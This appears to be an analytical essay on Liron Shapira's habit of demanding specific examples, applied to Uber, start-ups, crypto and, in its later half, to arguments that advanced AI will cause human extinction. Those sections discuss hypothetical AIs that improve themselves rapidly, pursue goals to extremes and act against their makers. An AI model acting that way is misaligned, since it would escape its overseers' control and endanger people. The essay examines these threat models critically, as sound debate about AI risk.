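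Shapira acknowledged that he started out thinking well of Uber, but replied that a starting opinion isn't a fixed conclusion, and that a coherent claim with even a little support would have changed his view. He said he was attempting Double Crux in good faith, and couldn't look for the belief underneath Steve's claim until he knew what the claim was. The dialogue can't show whether he would have changed his mind, because he chose what Steve says. He conceded the point about tone and cut what he called "gratuitous yuckiness". The company is now the fictional Acme, and the ball pit belongs to an imaginary malicious Steve.

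The post came up again in LessWrong's 2019 Review, in which members looked back at that year's posts and voted on the best. One member nominated the whole series, saying it taught some key lessons "better than any other place on the internet that I know". Another had often thought back to it and now believed that trying to be more specific helps in many situations, although they found the presentation a bit loud. But one reviewer called the post annoying and boring and said a much shorter version would be worth linking to. Another hoped to keep it out of the forum's next book unless Shapira changed the central example. In his own review, Shapira admitted that he had broken "a bunch of important LW norms".

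Statistical claims are a harder problem for the method than its tone. A commenter gave the example of Robin Hanson's view that medical insurance doesn't make people healthier on average. The evidence for that view is outcomes across many people, which no single patient can show. Shapira replied that Hanson would pass the test easily, and made up an example for him in which an insured man has a heart attack at 60 and gets bypass surgery. Without insurance, the man would have had the same operation and paid it off over several years.

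The commenter then made up a different one. Alice sees a doctor about something minor because she is insured, and catches a drug-resistant infection there. In Shapira's story insurance makes no difference to the patient's health. In the commenter's it does harm, which benefits to other patients would have to cancel out. Hanson's claim is about an average:

average of (health with insurance − health without it) ≈ 0.

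If half of all patients gained a year of life from insurance and the other half lost one, the claim would be exactly true, and Shapira's unaffected man wouldn't exist. His example shows that the claim could mean something, but it may mislead the listener about why it's true.

Shapira said he had never met a coherent generalisation that he couldn't easily illustrate. He also said his trick probably wouldn't work on anyone who talks about causal models. He meant it for "the average untrained arguer" and for catching his own vague thoughts. That is a sensible use, but a more modest one than the superpower described in the introduction.

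Another reader asked why Hanson should be treated more leniently than Steve. Shapira answered that anyone can work out what Hanson's claim predicts, for example that an insured cancer patient should expect to live no longer than an uninsured one. But people would disagree about whether Uber would still be exploiting its drivers if it paid them all a flat $15 an hour. That Uber question is a Monday-Tuesday question, and it would have worked better in the dialogue than his argument about vacation pay.

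In the comments on *How Specificity Works*, a reader worried that the series would produce "better arguers and worse reasoners", because good thinkers go up the ladder of abstraction as well as down. Shapira asked for an example of specificity doing harm, rejected the first few, and wrote "What's one specific example???" The reader eventually described a discussion at the EA Hotel, a residence for effective altruists. The group was still trying out ways to think about a problem when somebody insisted on knowing exactly what they would expect to see. They then got stuck for about 20 minutes on the idea they had at that moment. Shapira wasn't sure that specificity was to blame, but he proposed as a compromise that people who make a claim should try to give specifics, while people who are still exploring needn't do so yet.

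### Start-ups

In *The Power to Judge Startup Ideas*, Shapira (2019) applies the same test to the claim that a new company will make a lot of money. He asks the founder for a "Value Prop Story" about one customer, real or imagined, with a particular problem. The story has to describe what the customer does about the problem now, why this isn't good enough, and how the product would help. For his own company, Relationship Hero, he describes a 23-year-old man who spends an hour a day on Tinder and gets a date every two months. Coaches help him write his messages, and he gets a date every week.

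Shapira guesses that about 80% of early-stage start-ups have no specific user in mind. He compares testing whether a start-up can tell a story about a specific user to checking 583 × 772 on a calculator. Since 3 × 2 = 6, the answer must end in 6, and most typing errors would give some other last digit. The test's usefulness to an investor depends on how many good companies fail it. Suppose that 5 start-ups in 100 will succeed and 20 can tell a story. If all 5 are among the 20, passing raises a company's chance of success from 5% to 25%, and investors can ignore the other 80. If only half of the future successes can tell a story, the chance is 12.5% for companies that pass and about 3% for those that fail, and investors who relied on the test would miss half the winners.

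A commenter thought many good companies would fail Shapira's test. The commenter argued that food-delivery and bike-sharing firms copy one another, and that the winner may just be better at hiring, advertising or keeping costs down. Shapira said he couldn't think of a company that won without offering some particular customer something much better, and that superior design or support would count. He later proposed a stricter test, under which at least one user must be willing to pay an hour's wages a month for the product.

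One of Shapira's own examples shows that someone who struggles to give a specific answer may still have a good one. He quotes an exchange from Yudkowsky's *Be Specific* in which a founder can't explain what his analytics company does that its rival Mixpanel doesn't. Shapira leaves out Yudkowsky's footnote, which reports that the founder did have a good answer. His customers could write their own code to track, for instance, only shoppers who had spent more than $200, which Mixpanel supposedly didn't allow. It took nearly the whole session to get this out of him.

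Shapira also started a blog, Bloated MVP, to collect examples of start-ups that made this mistake. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that a company can offer to customers. He told Stoa Conversations that the word "product" misleads founders into spending six months on an app. If they want to help people book ski lodges, they can call a lodge and book it for one person.

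His main example in the essay is Golden, a rival to Wikipedia that had raised $5 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other investors. On Twitter he asked its founder, Jude Gomila, for one use that was better than putting the same writing effort into an existing site. Gomila replied with a long list of features and some links, the first two to Golden's pages on a genus of bacteria and a biotechnology company. Shapira invited readers to compare those two pages with Wikipedia's.

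But Gomila's list also included dropping Wikipedia's rule that a subject must be notable. Four months earlier, Tech Brew's *Say Hello to Wikipedia’s Younger, Tech-Savvier Sibling* (2019) had reported that Gomila, as an investor, found it hard to get detailed information on subjects such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and complained that Wikipedia often took down pages on subjects it didn't consider notable. His account contains most of a Value Prop Story. When a reader defended Golden, Shapira agreed that the notability story passed his check, but he remained very sceptical of the company because it offered many small improvements instead of one big one.

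In April 2024 ComplyAdvantage, which helps banks detect financial crime, bought Golden. Finovate's *ComplyAdvantage Acquires Knowledge Graph Creator Golden* reported that Andreessen Horowitz became a top shareholder of the buyer and that the companies didn't disclose the price. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Golden's investors did well. Tech.eu's *a16z-backed ComplyAdvantage acquires US company Golden* (2024) described Golden as building a "knowledge graph", a map of the links between people, companies and other things. The programmer Ciro Santilli, who keeps notes on such sites, thought Golden had lost its encyclopedia side. Shapira's doubts about a new Wikipedia look justified, but ComplyAdvantage said Golden brought it an extensive base of American customers, so people did want something Golden made.

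Most start-ups fail, so being right about one failure proves little. A reader commented that spotting bad companies was useless to anyone who couldn't bet against them. Shapira said he mainly wanted to help founders, but guessed that an investor who put $10,000 into each of 30 smart, hard-working founders with one strong story would earn about 30% a year. In the same thread, a reader who had never believed that people would search for apps nearly as often as for web pages asked how the test applied to Quixey, and Shapira agreed that "Liron_2009 was super wrong".

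### Crypto

In September 2021, Shapira criticized the arguments of Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, in a post called "Chris Dixon's Crypto Claims are Logically Flimsy". Dixon believed that blockchains, shared records that many computers keep without a central operator, would remove intermediaries from the internet. Shapira couldn't see how this differed from what people could already do, and he wanted an example of a crypto project that was better than the best non-crypto alternative.

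A commenter gave five reasons why blockchain apps should take a smaller cut of their users' money. One was that competitors can see an app's data and copy its code, so an app that charges too much will soon face a cheaper copy. Shapira accepted that the reasons were consistent but asked for an example, such as a rival to Spotify that took a smaller cut and saved enough to cover the extra cost of using a blockchain. The commenter thought it unrealistic to judge single companies eight years ahead, and instead predicted that within ten years at least three of the major technology companies would each have a blockchain app with 10 million monthly users. This prediction is arguably better than an example because readers will be able to check it by 2031.

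Shapira (2021) wrote a follow-up, *Naval Ravikant and Chris Dixon Didn’t Explain Any Web3 Use Cases*, after listening to Ravikant on Tim Ferriss's podcast. He complained that the two investors were putting millions of dollars into crypto, and encouraging others to do the same, based on claims that nobody had tested by asking for specifics.

Shapira also has a general argument for why nobody supplies the examples. He says blockchains add only one thing to older technology, the prevention of double spending. Anyone can copy a digital file, so a buyer might send the same coin to two sellers. A digital signature proves that the buyer sent it, but not which seller got it first. Banks solve this by keeping the accounts themselves, and a blockchain lets strangers agree on the order of payments without a bank. Shapira concludes that the technology is good for cryptocurrency and nothing else. Unlike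 a request for examples, this argument gives a reason to think there are none. Answering it would require naming something else that blockchains add. The commenter had tried to do so by pointing out that nobody can change the rules of a blockchain program once it's running.

Dixon had another chance to give examples in his 2024 book, *Read Write Own*. *Molly White Reviews Blockchain Book* (Schneier, 2024) quotes White's finding that the book doesn't identify one blockchain project that has provided a non-speculative service at scale. The closest it comes is Helium, which Dixon presents as a grassroots internet provider. White objects that Helium offered LoRaWAN, a low-power radio network for devices, rather than internet access, and that by the time Dixon was writing, hotspot hosts had long been unable to break even.

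White runs a website that catalogues crypto's failures, so she was unlikely to enjoy the book. Evan Armstrong, lead writer at the online publication Every, was a little kinder. He thought the promise of crypto was "greatly inflated" but that blockchains could solve some niche problems. Dixon still argues, in Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, that the technology can take power from the big platforms. Shapira's complaint about Dixon's missing examples has held up well. His broader claim, that blockchains have no use beyond cryptocurrency, is too strong if Armstrong is right about the niche problems.

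## How the background shaped the case for AI doom

Before Dixon's book came out, Shapira had begun questioning a different group, people who thought advanced AI would probably be safe. Two LessWrong posts from 2023 contain much of his own case. Its premises come largely from Yudkowsky, but Shapira found some new ways to argue for them.

### Room above human intelligence

The case starts from the claim that a mind can be far more intelligent than any person. Shapira defended this to Jaffee in December 2023 by comparing people with two ideal reasoners. AIXI, a mathematical model devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, learns perfectly from its evidence and always picks the action with the best predicted result, though no real computer could run it. The outcome pump, Yudkowsky's thought experiment, finds whichever action makes a desired outcome most likely. People fall far short of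 both. Shapira thinks somebody in 1800 could have understood relativity if a teacher had explained the steps, so a better mind could have found it much sooner.

He also thinks that intelligence doesn't need very complicated algorithms. Evolution got from apes to humans in a few steps, and human heads might have kept growing if birth were easier and brains needed less food. A reader of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the first of the two posts, named Yudkowsky's paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" as the main place where he argues this, and said that two later books had convinced them he was very wrong. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* credits human uniqueness mainly to better ways of passing on knowledge. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Advantage* reports that large primates already need more than eight hours a day to find and eat enough food for the brains they have.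 If the books are right, human evolution is poor evidence that greater intelligence is easy to reach, though neither book sets a limit on machine intelligence.

### The argument with Hanson

The next premise is foom, in which an AI improves itself very quickly to far above human ability. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on Overcoming Bias in 2008. In 2023 Hanson restated his view, which starts from the history of economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If past trends continue, some time in the next few centuries it will go through a transition lasting about a decade, probably because of AI, and may then double every few months. Hanson thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI wasn't doing what its owners wanted.

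Shapira answered in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that there is a threshold somewhere near human-level intelligence, and that nothing below it tells anyone much about what happens above it. He compared the present to a pile of uranium whose multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is approaching 1. After n generations the reaction has changed in size by a factor of

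kⁿ.

Shapira wasn't impressed by Hanson's reminder that people had panicked about automation roughly every thirty years since the 1930s and had always been wrong. His reason was an old comparison of Yudkowsky's between AI and a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. Over 1,000 generations, a reaction with k = 0.99 falls to about 0.00004 of its starting level, while one with k = 1.01 grows to about 21,000 times that level. The comparison shows how a threshold would behave, but not whether AI has one.

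Shapira's challenge to Hanson's method is more his own. He asked what rule allows anyone to predict AI from growth trends, and tested the idea on the case of a 100-megaton bomb accidentally dropped on New York. To judge whether it would wipe out humanity, a sensible person would work out the effects of the blast and of losing a region 300 miles wide. Nobody would object that the world economy has never changed so quickly. Shapira suspected that people can tell when a trend is relevant only after working out how the thing in question operates.

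Here Shapira applies his habit of asking for specifics to a method of reasoning, and he exposes a gap in Hanson's argument. But the bomb is an easy case because physicists understand explosions. Shapira couldn't analyze AI in the same way because nobody had a tested theory of how an AI improves itself.

Hanson made a similar complaint in the comments. He wrote that Shapira kept talking about one AI far more intelligent than all the others, but such an AI exists only after a foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice it growing. Shapira replied with a story about Richard Feynman, who prevented an accident during the Manhattan Project by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. He argued that each advance in AI depends on luck in the same way, and he didn't see why there was more than a 90% chance that the whole process would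 go at a survivable pace. Hanson answered that Shapira offered no basis for estimating the pace: "You only appeal to uncertainty." Shapira said that simple programs capable of planning almost anything must exist, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long.

Hanson and Shapira did identify their disagreement, which is about how fast an AI grows before it is superintelligent. But only Hanson made a specific claim, that the transition would take about a decade, and Shapira answered with a question, which he wouldn't have accepted from a start-up founder. Another commenter supplied the scenario Shapira needed, in which a company trains a new kind of model with no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing to stop the training automatically. Even if the company notices and pauses, an impatient employee may take the design to a less careful rival. A different commenter answered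 Hanson's faith in testing by citing Heartbleed and Log4Shell, security flaws that went undiscovered in widely used internet software for about two and seven years, respectively.

Shapira's habits of argument in this post also come from LessWrong. He graded Hanson's summary of the pessimists' view by the Ideological Turing Test, which asks whether a believer could have written it. He passed Hanson's account of foom but failed his remark that worriers often justify large cuts in AI progress by citing a tiny chance of disaster, because the usual estimate among the worried was at least 5%. Shapira ended by saying that he might simply be wrong. The two recorded a debate in July 2024, and four days later Shapira posted highlights with his own analysis on LessWrong.

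### Goal-completeness

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, from December 2023, Shapira argues that AI will come to pursue goals whether or not its makers design it to. He quotes Yudkowsky's version of the idea, "Having goals is a natural way of solving problems," and adds his own comparison with computers.

A Turing-complete machine can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Early video games such as Breakout, from 1976, ran on circuits built for a single game. Within a few years games had become programs running on general-purpose chips, and today the computer in an electric toothbrush has much the same design as the one that guided the Apollo lander. Shapira thinks an observer in the 1970s could have predicted this by noticing that games, word processors and oven timers all process information. He calls an AI goal-complete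 if it can take any goal and choose actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Since people use most tools to steer the future in some way, he expects AI to become goal-complete, much as these devices became Turing-complete.

A reader objected with the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no search method beats blind guessing on average over all possible functions. Most conceivable goals are absurd demands about the position of every atom, and the reader argued that over all of them a superintelligence would do no better than a random machine. But the theorem applies to a searcher that doesn't know the function beforehand, and a goal-complete AI receives its goal as an input. Suppose a world has three possible outcomes and a goal is any set of acceptable ones, which makes 2³ = 8 goals. A machine that picks an outcome at random satisfies half of them on average, while one that knows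 the goal and can bring about any outcome satisfies 7, failing only the goal with no acceptable outcomes. Shapira himself replied more loosely that the reader was being pedantic, and that one could just as well complain that most Turing machines print nonsense.

A computer engineer made a better objection, arguing that general-purpose chips took over because they were cheap and reliable. Even so, a water heater the engineer had examined included a fuse to cut the power if the heating element stayed on, because its designer didn't trust the chip. The engineer argued that designers would be even more suspicious of a goal-directed AI, and would use narrower systems wherever a failure could do harm. Shapira answered that he saw no reason to expect general AI to be less reliable, and that companies would choose it because it would perform better. He has been largely right about what people buy.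 By early 2026 he was handing most of his own programming to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

The analogy doesn't show that an AI would act against its makers. A Turing-complete machine runs whatever program its owner loads, so a goal-complete AI ought to pursue whatever goal its owner gives it, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Shapira tried to address this in the Jaffee interview. He said that nearly all the complexity of such a system is in the machinery for reaching goals, while the goal itself is short, perhaps a few sentences of English. On this view, a very capable and helpful chatbot would be only a small change away from one that destroys the world. This explains how a mistake or a thief could cause a disaster, but Shapira still needs Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it is to give an AI the right values to show that the makers will probably get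 the goal wrong.

He now states that step separately. At LessOnline in June 2026, Shapira defended three claims against a series of challengers: godlike AI is coming soon, people won't align the first ones, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. The third claim goes further than either of the 2023 posts.

### The 50% figure

Shapira told Jaffee that his P(doom) was "50% by 2040", or anywhere from 10% to 90%. Jaffee had just raised an objection from the physicist David Deutsch. In Jaffee's paraphrase, Deutsch said that the way to get a P(doom) is to pick a number between zero and one, not too close to either end.

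Shapira replied that anyone who makes decisions by expected value has to put in one number. The range describes the different pictures of the future behind that number. In one, countries cooperate to stop AI, and in another they race ahead. If the chance of doom is 10% in the first and 90% in the second, and both are equally likely, then

½ × 10% + ½ × 90% = 50%.

So the two statements are compatible, and the single number can matter. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of doom by a tenth but have drawbacks that a government considers as bad as a 3% chance of doom. The treaty is worth signing if the risk is 50%, because it removes five percentage points, but not if the risk is 10%, because it removes only one.

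To show that 50% isn't arbitrary, Shapira asks people to start from 0.01%. Most will agree that this is too low, because the chance that foom is real must be higher. As they move up, they should eventually reach a figure that feels vague but that they can't improve on. But this mostly rules out numbers near 0% or 100%, which is the procedure Deutsch was making fun of. Any reason for choosing 50% in particular has to come from the arguments about foom and goals.

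Shapira doesn't insist on 50%. He told Jaffee he was happy to leave people at 10%. In June 2026 he said that any double-digit estimate was fine, and that he used 50% partly to express how overconfident he found people who say 0.01%.

In November 2024 he debated the question with followers of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists shouldn't try to find probable theories, since a theory that says more is always less likely to be true. For any two claims,

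P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A theory that explains both planets and tides is less probable than the part of it that explains only planets, but scientists rightly prefer the full theory. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it.

The first argument has little force against Shapira, because his 50% is a bet on an event, not a rating of a theory. The second is more serious, because the chance of doom depends on what researchers will discover about controlling AI. In 2026, Shapira defended such probabilities by arguing that people regularly bet on unprecedented events in prediction markets, and that some are consistently good at it. That is fair evidence that these probabilities can be meaningful. But those bettors earned their reputations on many questions that were later resolved, and nobody can build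 a similar record on human extinction.

Another problem with his appeal to skilled forecasters is that he cites them as proof that the method works but sets aside most of their answer on AI risk. When a group of them estimated that risk in 2022, their figures were far below his. The blogger Scott Alexander had recently lowered his own figure from 33% to 20%, partly in response, but Shapira told Jaffee that he would lower his by only "a few percent". He gave reasonable grounds for doubting the survey. It predated ChatGPT, he said, and the forecasters had relied on how often such things happened in the past without studying the problem closely. He also suspected that the same methods would have missed the collapse of crypto's wider ambitions.

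Shapira was still saying 2040 on the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast in 2025, but by that October he was saying 50% by 2050 in *Eben Pagan (aka David DeAngelo) Interviews Liron* (2025), and he repeated that figure in June 2026. The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2023 he had put the risk at 60% or perhaps 70% by 2060, so his figure for 2050 would have been somewhere above 50%.

Shapira also said in June 2026 that there was a 10% chance of foom within a year or two and perhaps a 40% chance of doom by the early 2030s. That leaves only 10 percentage points for the years from then to 2050. On his numbers, humanity has a 60% chance of getting through the early 2030s, and if it does, the risk of doom in the rest of the period is 10/60, or about 17%. This fits his comment to Jaffee that a long wait without a foom would make him doubt his assumptions.

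Shapira first defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of all future value, then suggested that a cleaner definition might be a future worth less than the present. He also said that a simple extrapolation of economic growth gives a future worth a quadrillion times the present. Under his first definition, then, a future worth almost ten trillion times the present could count as doom. The second definition is much closer to what most people mean by the word.

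### Below Yudkowsky

Jaffee asked why Shapira's probability of doom was so much lower than Yudkowsky's, which he gave as 99.5%. Shapira said he accepted the core argument and had no concrete disagreement about AI. He disagreed only on peripheral questions, such as whether dogs are conscious, which Yudkowsky seems confident they aren't. Shapira thinks the probability is 99.5% if Yudkowsky's model is right, and he compares the laboratories to people building the first rocket ever and expecting it to reach orbit. But he also sees a 1% or 2% chance that Yudkowsky is completely clueless, and he thinks Yudkowsky would accept that.

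A correction of 2% can't bring 99.5% down to 50%, though. Let w be the probability that the model is right, and suppose the risk would be 10% if it were wrong. Then

0.995w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.5,

which gives w ≈ 0.45. Part of the difference could be the deadline, since the 99.5% came without one. But even Shapira's highest figure, 70% by 2060, makes w only about two-thirds. In practice he gives a good deal of weight to the possibility that the model is wrong, without saying which part of it he doubts.

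Shapira explained that he has an undergraduate's understanding of the subject and Yudkowsky has an expert's. Whenever he questioned Yudkowsky about a detail, he got a good answer, so he expected his future changes of mind to bring him closer to Yudkowsky. This breaks the rule that a forecast should already include whatever the forecaster expects to learn. Shapira knew this, and mentioned a principle that rationalists should "update all the way", but said he wasn't comfortable doing so yet. His lower estimate looks more like caution about his own judgment than an objection to the argument.

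By June 2026 Shapira said he agreed with Yudkowsky on "just about everything of import" and was in awe of him. He pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, had come to accept a risk of at least 10% to 20% two decades after Yudkowsky. That shows Yudkowsky noticed a serious possibility early, but not that 99.5% is a better estimate than Hinton's.

Some LessWrong readers thought this admiration had spoiled the September 2025 interview. Several complained of fawning. One had the impression from other episodes that Shapira's praise of Yudkowsky made guests uncomfortable, and another hesitated to share the interview because of its introduction. A third thought the two men agreed too much and wanted Shapira to present his guest with the views of other major figures. When somebody joked that the two should have pretended to disagree, this reader pointed out that they had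 something to discuss, since one put the chance of doom at 50% and the other at about 95%. Other readers defended the introduction as normal for a general audience. Shapira thanked the critics but stood by his praise, writing that a great deal of brilliant thinking was "localized in one living mind" and that he wouldn't want history books to forget it.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had made the general case against deferring to Yudkowsky in a 2022 EA Forum post, "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He argued that Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions about technology was mixed at best, and that people who praise him for being early on AI tend to forget the ones he got wrong. For example, in 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. A prediction made at that age is only weak evidence of his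 judgment now. But Garfinkel's point applies directly to Shapira, who is in awe of Yudkowsky mainly because of his record and expects to move towards Yudkowsky's views for the same reason.

### Friendly agents

In early 2026, Shapira saw unexpected evidence from Claude Code. It could do in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend, and when it finished a task, it stopped and waited for the next one. He had believed it would be hard to keep even an AI asked to fetch coffee from pursuing that goal to extremes. Now he said he was losing this view, and that building useful agents that do what people want had been easier than he thought. He called this a slight but significant update. To discuss what it meant, he interviewed Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute with a P(doom) of about 90%, and posted the conversation on LessWrong in March.

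Byrnes thought it meant very little. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing, and that this keeps them fairly nice. He expects a later kind of AI that chooses actions by their results, as people do when they plan, and thinks it will be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. Shapira compared today's AI to an aeroplane, which needs air to fly, and the later kind to a rocket.

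If Byrnes is right, friendly agents are about equally likely whether or not later AI is deadly, so they are hardly evidence either way. But the same reply could be made however well AIs behaved, until the new kind of AI arrived. Shapira had used a similar argument about the world's survival so far.

But Shapira questioned his guest when Byrnes said that language models couldn't keep building on their own new ideas for years, as people have done in mathematics. Shapira wanted an example of something an ordinary person does. He has a standard version of this question for followers of Deutsch, who say that AI can't be truly creative. He asks them to name something specific that a human would do in a typical year and an AI can't. When they answer that AI can't invent general relativity, he points out that they can't either.

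Byrnes gave as examples learning to pack groceries well, and controlling an oddly shaped robot body after a month's practice. Shapira replied that robots were improving quickly, and Byrnes admitted that he hadn't followed the details. A little later Byrnes said he had lost track of what they were arguing about. The question had helped clarify that his claim was about how people and machines learn, not about a list of tasks. But asking for more tasks couldn't settle that claim, and it led them away from whether an AI that keeps teaching itself would stay friendly.

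Shapira told Jaffee in 2023 that he would make a small update each time an AI did something new without a foom. He would make a large one only if an AI became better than people at general problem solving, or at being a chief executive, and there was still no foom. His reaction to Claude Code followed that rule, which counts in his favour.

The update is harder to find in his numbers. He gave a figure of 50% by 2050 both in October 2025, before the interview with Byrnes, and in June 2026, after it. Starting from even odds, evidence that is 1.5 times as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one should lower the probability of doom to 40%. The ratio has to be below about 1.1 for the figure to stay at 50% when rounded to the nearest five points. Shapira may have thought the evidence was that weak, or that the agents' surprising ability cancelled out their surprising friendliness. An outsider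 can't tell which explanation is right, if either, because he hasn't published the calculation and the figure has a range of 10% to 90% around it.
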